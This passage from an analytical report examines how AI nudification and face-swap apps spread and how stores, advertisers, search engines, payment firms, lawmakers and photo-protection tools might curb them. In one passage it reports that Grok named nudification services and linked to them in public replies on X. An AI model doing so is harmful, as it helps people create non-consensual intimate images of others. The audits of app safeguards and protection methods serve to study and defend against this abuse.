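| January 2026 | 55 on Google, 47 on Apple | 705 million | $117 million | 17 cents |
| Follow-up | About 38 | 483 million | More than $122 million | 25 cents |
| October 2026 | 135 | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion | 71 cents |

Revenue in October was 33 times the January figure, but the list had at most two and a half times as many apps. Nudification cannot have grown that much in nine months. The increase more likely comes from very popular general-purpose apps on the October list. Sherman gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion, and people pay for Grok for many reasons. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the October list also included apps that could put someone in a bikini or lingerie but not make nudes.

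A few such apps could account for nearly all the difference. The January apps earned an average of about $1.15 million per store listing. If 130 of the October apps earned the same, they would have made about $150 million, and the other five would have made $3.75 billion.

Sherman also writes that Apple and Google made the $3.9 billion, but the Tech Transparency Project attributes it to the apps, and a store normally keeps only a commission. Revenue from undressing people is more plausibly in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) gives more than $100 million for apps that Meta's advertisements promoted for this purpose. Some of that money may also have come from harmless uses.

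The October count is still good evidence of access, because a 13-year-old who can download a general app that can make fake nude images of classmates doesn't need a specialised one.

### Apps that never mention nudity

Daffalla and colleagues tested whether ordinary face-swap apps would make sexual fakes. These apps are dual-use because the same function can put a friend's face on a film poster or on a naked body. The researchers collected 420 apps by searching both app stores for a single phrase, then excluded 265 that were broken, no longer available or did not let users combine any two pictures they chose.

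They tested each of the remaining 155 apps four times. Each time, they gave the app an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and another of a naked body, and asked it to combine them. The pairs covered men and women with lighter and darker skin.

| Result | Apple | Google | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| App completed all four swaps | 68 | 41 | 109 (70%) |
| App refused some swaps | 7 | 9 | 16 (10%) |
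| App refused all four | 10 | 20 | 30 (19%) |
| Apps tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

None of the 155 store descriptions mentioned nudity or undressing, so a store that looked only for such words would have missed all 109 apps without a working safeguard. Popularity did not predict safety either. Of the 106 apps with terms of service, 38 required users to have the consent of the people in the pictures, but those apps were no more likely to block a nude swap. Some apps warned users not to upload explicit pictures and then processed them anyway.

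Of the 16 apps that refused only some swaps, half allowed just one test swap, and in each case it involved a darker-skinned person. A filter with this gap leaves darker-skinned people less protected, and an app store that tested only pictures of lighter-skinned people could approve an unsafe app.

Google's rules probably explain part of the gap between the stores. Google required apps that generate content with AI to prevent prohibited material, while Apple had no specific rule on generative AI at the time of the tests. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers could not separate the effect of the rule from other differences between the stores. Even with the rule, 59 per cent of the apps tested from Google's store failed completely.

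Daffalla and colleagues recommend that stores test the apps themselves, which would be cheap. If each test took 15 minutes of a $20-an-hour employee's time, checking all 155 apps would cost about $775 in wages, plus roughly $440 in access fees for the 78 that charged for face swaps. Stores would have to repeat the tests whenever an app changed, and some apps might detect the tester. Lawyers may also worry about handling nude images, so the researchers want legal protection for people who test in good faith.

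Developers could also install nudity filters. Of the apps whose privacy policies specified where they processed faces, 81 used the developer's servers and 17 used the customer's phone. A developer who controls the servers can block a request there.

The audit probably undercounts unsafe apps because it left out tools that swap faces only in videos. The apps that failed required users to supply an image of a naked body, which takes a little more effort than using a nudification site.

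### Advertising

Meta prohibits advertisements for nudification services, and in June 2025 it promised to crack down on them. Indicator still found more than 25,000 during 2025. Its next audit found at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December, leading to 13 websites and six apps. Both counts are minimums, and Indicator could not count the advertisements that Meta rejected. The figures therefore show that enforcement missed many advertisements, but not whether it reduced the total.

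Patane, who followed the trade from August 2025 to March 2026, found that operators had replaced explicit words in their advertisements with hints and pictures that looked censored. The advertisements often led to web addresses that gave no sign of what the service did, and networks of Facebook pages with little activity paid for them. This adaptation suggests that the rules make operators lose some sales, because some people who would have wanted the product will not recognise it from a hint.

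How much a complete ban would achieve depends on the kind of service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue attributes about 855,000 visits to the ten busiest websites over three months to Facebook and Instagram, and 4.39 million to display advertising on all sites. Even if Meta had carried all of that advertising, losing both sources would have reduced these websites' 161 million visits by about 3 per cent, plus any later visits by people who first came that way. YouTube sent 1.82 million visitors, more than any other social network, although its policies prohibit links to sexually explicit sites.

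Disguised apps depend more on advertising, because their store pages do not tell customers what they can do. Paul Bouchaud, who investigated the 400 linked apps and domains, found that arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger for the explicit version. Meta says it banned the operator in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, but apps from the network remained in Apple's store until November 2026. An operator banned by one company can still use other companies' platforms unless the companies tell one another whom they have banned.

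### Search engines and chatbots

Search engines bring the sites about 40 million of their 161 million visitors, far more than display advertising does. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tried simple searches on the three engines most used in Britain, all three returned links to nudification tools on the first page. Many of the links were in articles ranking the "best" tools, including one on a website about crochet.

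Search companies could demote these pages, as they have done with pirated films, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on nudification. If every search visitor gave up, the ten busiest sites would lose a quarter of their visits, which is a rough upper limit on the short-run effect. Over time they could lose more, because some people who now type in the address originally found the site through a search.

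Promoters would resist efforts to cut off nudification services. Patane found that people who appeared to be earning commissions from these services had placed promotional documents on dozens of university and government websites, which search engines tend to treat as reliable. Search companies would therefore have to judge individual pages as well as whole sites, and the owners of those websites would have to remove the documents.

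Chatbots are becoming another way to search. The institute directly asked six of them, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, for a list of nudification apps, and all six refused. But Patane saw Grok name such services and link to them in public replies on X when users asked which app had altered a particular picture. The findings are compatible because the requests were different.

### Payments

Payment companies can get a website to change its rules within days, as they did with Civitai in 2025. Nudification services are harder for them to identify. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the names of mainstream payment firms on many of the 181 sites, including Square on 39 and PayPal on 20, but did not check whether the sites could take payments through them. When it examined 28 sites more closely, it found that some payments that looked like ordinary card purchases went through cryptocurrency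 intermediaries, so a card company might not recognise the seller.

In CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says*, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat says the operators of one popular service are "obviously trying to mask their payments". Some money also passes through the app stores, because many nudification bots on Telegram accept Telegram's own currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google. The two companies therefore help fund a trade that their own store rules ban.

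If card companies refused to process payments for nudification services, the effect would depend on what each service sells. Of the thousand hypothetical makers, 600 would pay 31 cents for one image. If paying another way were as off-putting as a 60-cent fee, the 300 who value a fake at only 50 cents would drop out. The 50 who would buy a $9.99 subscription value a fake at $20 or more, so the same nuisance would not stop them. Payment refusal should therefore matter most to casual buyers and to teenagers, who may have no other way to pay.

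Refusal does nothing about free images or the software that people run at home, because there is no payment to block.

### Letters from public authorities

In July 2026 the San Francisco city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 apps, eight from Apple's store and five from Google's, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI* (2026). The city made the demand in cease-and-desist letters, although the headline of Tate (2026), *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, makes it sound like a court order. Apple then removed several of the apps, according to Pal (2026), *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

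The companies quickly removed the apps named in the letters, but they did not clear out the rest. Three months later, the Tech Transparency Project's test accounts could still reach 135 apps. A city would need a permanent team of investigators to keep up this way, while the stores already employ people to review apps.

Officials have also sent companies letters with broader demands, which the companies can answer without changing anything. Sherman notes that 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in August 2025 asking them to act. On 18 November 2026, three senators asked Apple and Google about their ability to identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval, and asked Meta about its advertisements.

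These demands have little force under American law. Daffalla and colleagues explain that Section 230 largely protects app stores from liability for what people make with the apps they list. The Take It Down Act's removal duty covers neither app stores nor typical face-swap apps. The researchers suggest that courts might still hold a company responsible if it encourages the abuse. A federal court once refused Section 230 protection to a flat-sharing website that required users to state illegal preferences, such as the sex of a flatmate. An app whose tutorials hint at sexual uses might similarly lose its protection, but a court would have to accept this theory.

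Britain's rules also have gaps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that the Online Safety Act treats app stores only as ancillary services, so the main duties Ofcom enforces do not fully apply to them. Ofcom has published non-binding guidance urging large and risky services to detect intimate images themselves, and plans to report by mid-2027 on how well companies have followed it.

Large companies are also less likely to lose their suppliers. During the Grok scandal, Apple and Google came under pressure to remove the X and Grok apps, but both apps were still available nearly a year later. Suppliers can easily replace a small operator's business, while hundreds of millions of users would notice if X's app disappeared. The threat of refusal therefore works best against small operators, which can also reopen under a new name most easily.

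### Banning the tools

In April 2026 Minnesota passed the first American state law banning nudification apps. Such a ban has an advantage over laws against individual makers because there are far fewer operators than makers. Three cases a year against the 181 known websites would give each site about a one in 60 chance of facing a case, compared with roughly one in 3,600 under the Take It Down Act for people who publish sexual fakes. A successful case also removes a tool from all its customers at once, though some will find another.

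A ban could also make suppliers act. A domain registrar or payment firm can say that a lawful customer's conduct is not its concern. That is harder to say when the customer's business is illegal, so the supplier may drop the customer without waiting for a court order.

The main American objection concerns free speech. The First Amendment generally protects sexual images of adults, and a picture is lawful if the person in it agreed. Daffalla and colleagues warn that courts could strike down a ban on software that makes nudes, or even a rule requiring safety filters. A broad ban would stop people from making nudes of themselves, consenting partners and fictional characters. xAI is suing Minnesota over the state's law.

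Supporters of a ban can reply that the law can cover only images of identifiable people who have not consented, which leaves lawful pictures alone. They can also argue that selling a service that digitally undresses strangers is a commercial activity and expresses no opinion. These arguments are strong for sites like the 20 that Gibson and colleagues studied, none of which verified consent. They are weaker for a general image editor, where nude fakes may be a tiny share of what people make and a filter that blocks every nude would also block lawful ones.

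Judgments are also harder to enforce against developers abroad. Of the 70 Android face-swap apps in the audit, only three came from developers in the United States. Minnesota can win a judgment against a developer abroad and still have no practical way to collect the money, so it would have to rely on the American companies that list or host the app.

British law covers more stages of the abuse than American federal law does. A 2025 Act made it an offence to create a purported intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue says these offences took effect on 6 February 2026. They apply to people who make a fake without sharing it and to customers who commission one, both of whom can fall outside the Take It Down Act.

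The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, goes further by making it a crime to provide nudification tools. It also sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported intimate images. A new offence does not always take effect as soon as Parliament approves it. The 2025 Act, for example, did not take effect until February. On 1 April, the institute found that 163 of its 181 sites were accessible from Britain. Repeating that count after the ban takes effect would be a simple way to test it, although customers could still reach a blocked site from abroad.

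The European Union has proposed a wider prohibition. In May 2026, Daffalla and colleagues described provisional changes to the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, that would ban nudification apps and also dual-use apps without measures to prevent synthetic NCII. The dual-use provision would cover the 109 apps that failed every test in their audit, which a ban limited to apps that advertise undressing would miss. It would also place the cost of prevention on developers, who can install one filter for all their users.

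A ban's effect would fall mainly on websites and apps, since nobody can recall the open-weight models already on people's computers.

### Altering a photo before posting it

Some researchers have tried to protect the target's photographs instead of restricting the tools. Their methods add noise to a picture that is too faint for a person to notice but is meant to confuse an image generator. If this worked, a woman could treat her photos before posting them, and any later attempt to make fake nudes from them would fail.

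*BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods against nudification. The methods' developers had mostly tested them on harmless edits, such as changing the background. The researchers generated 648 pictures of clothed adults who do not exist, so that no real person would appear in the results. They applied each method to the pictures and then had an image model edit the clothing away.

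The study gives each result a protection score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the edit exposed nothing. The software checks for exposed body parts (scored 0 or 1) and measures the share of exposed skin (from 0 to 1). The protection score is 1 − S/2, where S is the sum of these two values.

Nudification tools of this kind redraw a chosen area of the picture, and the protective noise depends on guessing that area in advance. The table compares a perfect guess with a slightly wrong one.

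| Protection | Perfect guess | Slightly wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |

With a perfect guess of the area to be redrawn, only AdvPaint worked well. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard scored lower than no protection, and DiffVax left visible noise on the pictures. AdvPaint's score fell to 0.46 and then 0.28 as the guess got worse. The person in the photo cannot know which area a stranger's software will redraw, and Qiwei and colleagues found that ordinary editing software produces mismatches between the guessed and redrawn areas by default.

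The decline is more gradual than the paper's summary suggests, since AdvPaint at 0.74 was still far better than no protection at 0.15. Three of the methods also made it much harder for recognition software to match the face in the resulting image, which might help a target whom strangers would otherwise identify. It would help less in a school, where the boy sharing the picture can say who it is. All the tests used one older image model, for which researchers had designed most of these defences, so the defences may do worse against newer models.

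Even a perfect method would protect only treated pictures. A woman who treats 199 of her 200 online photos leaves one that a nudification site can use, and she has no control over her yearbook portrait or the picture a classmate takes at lunch.
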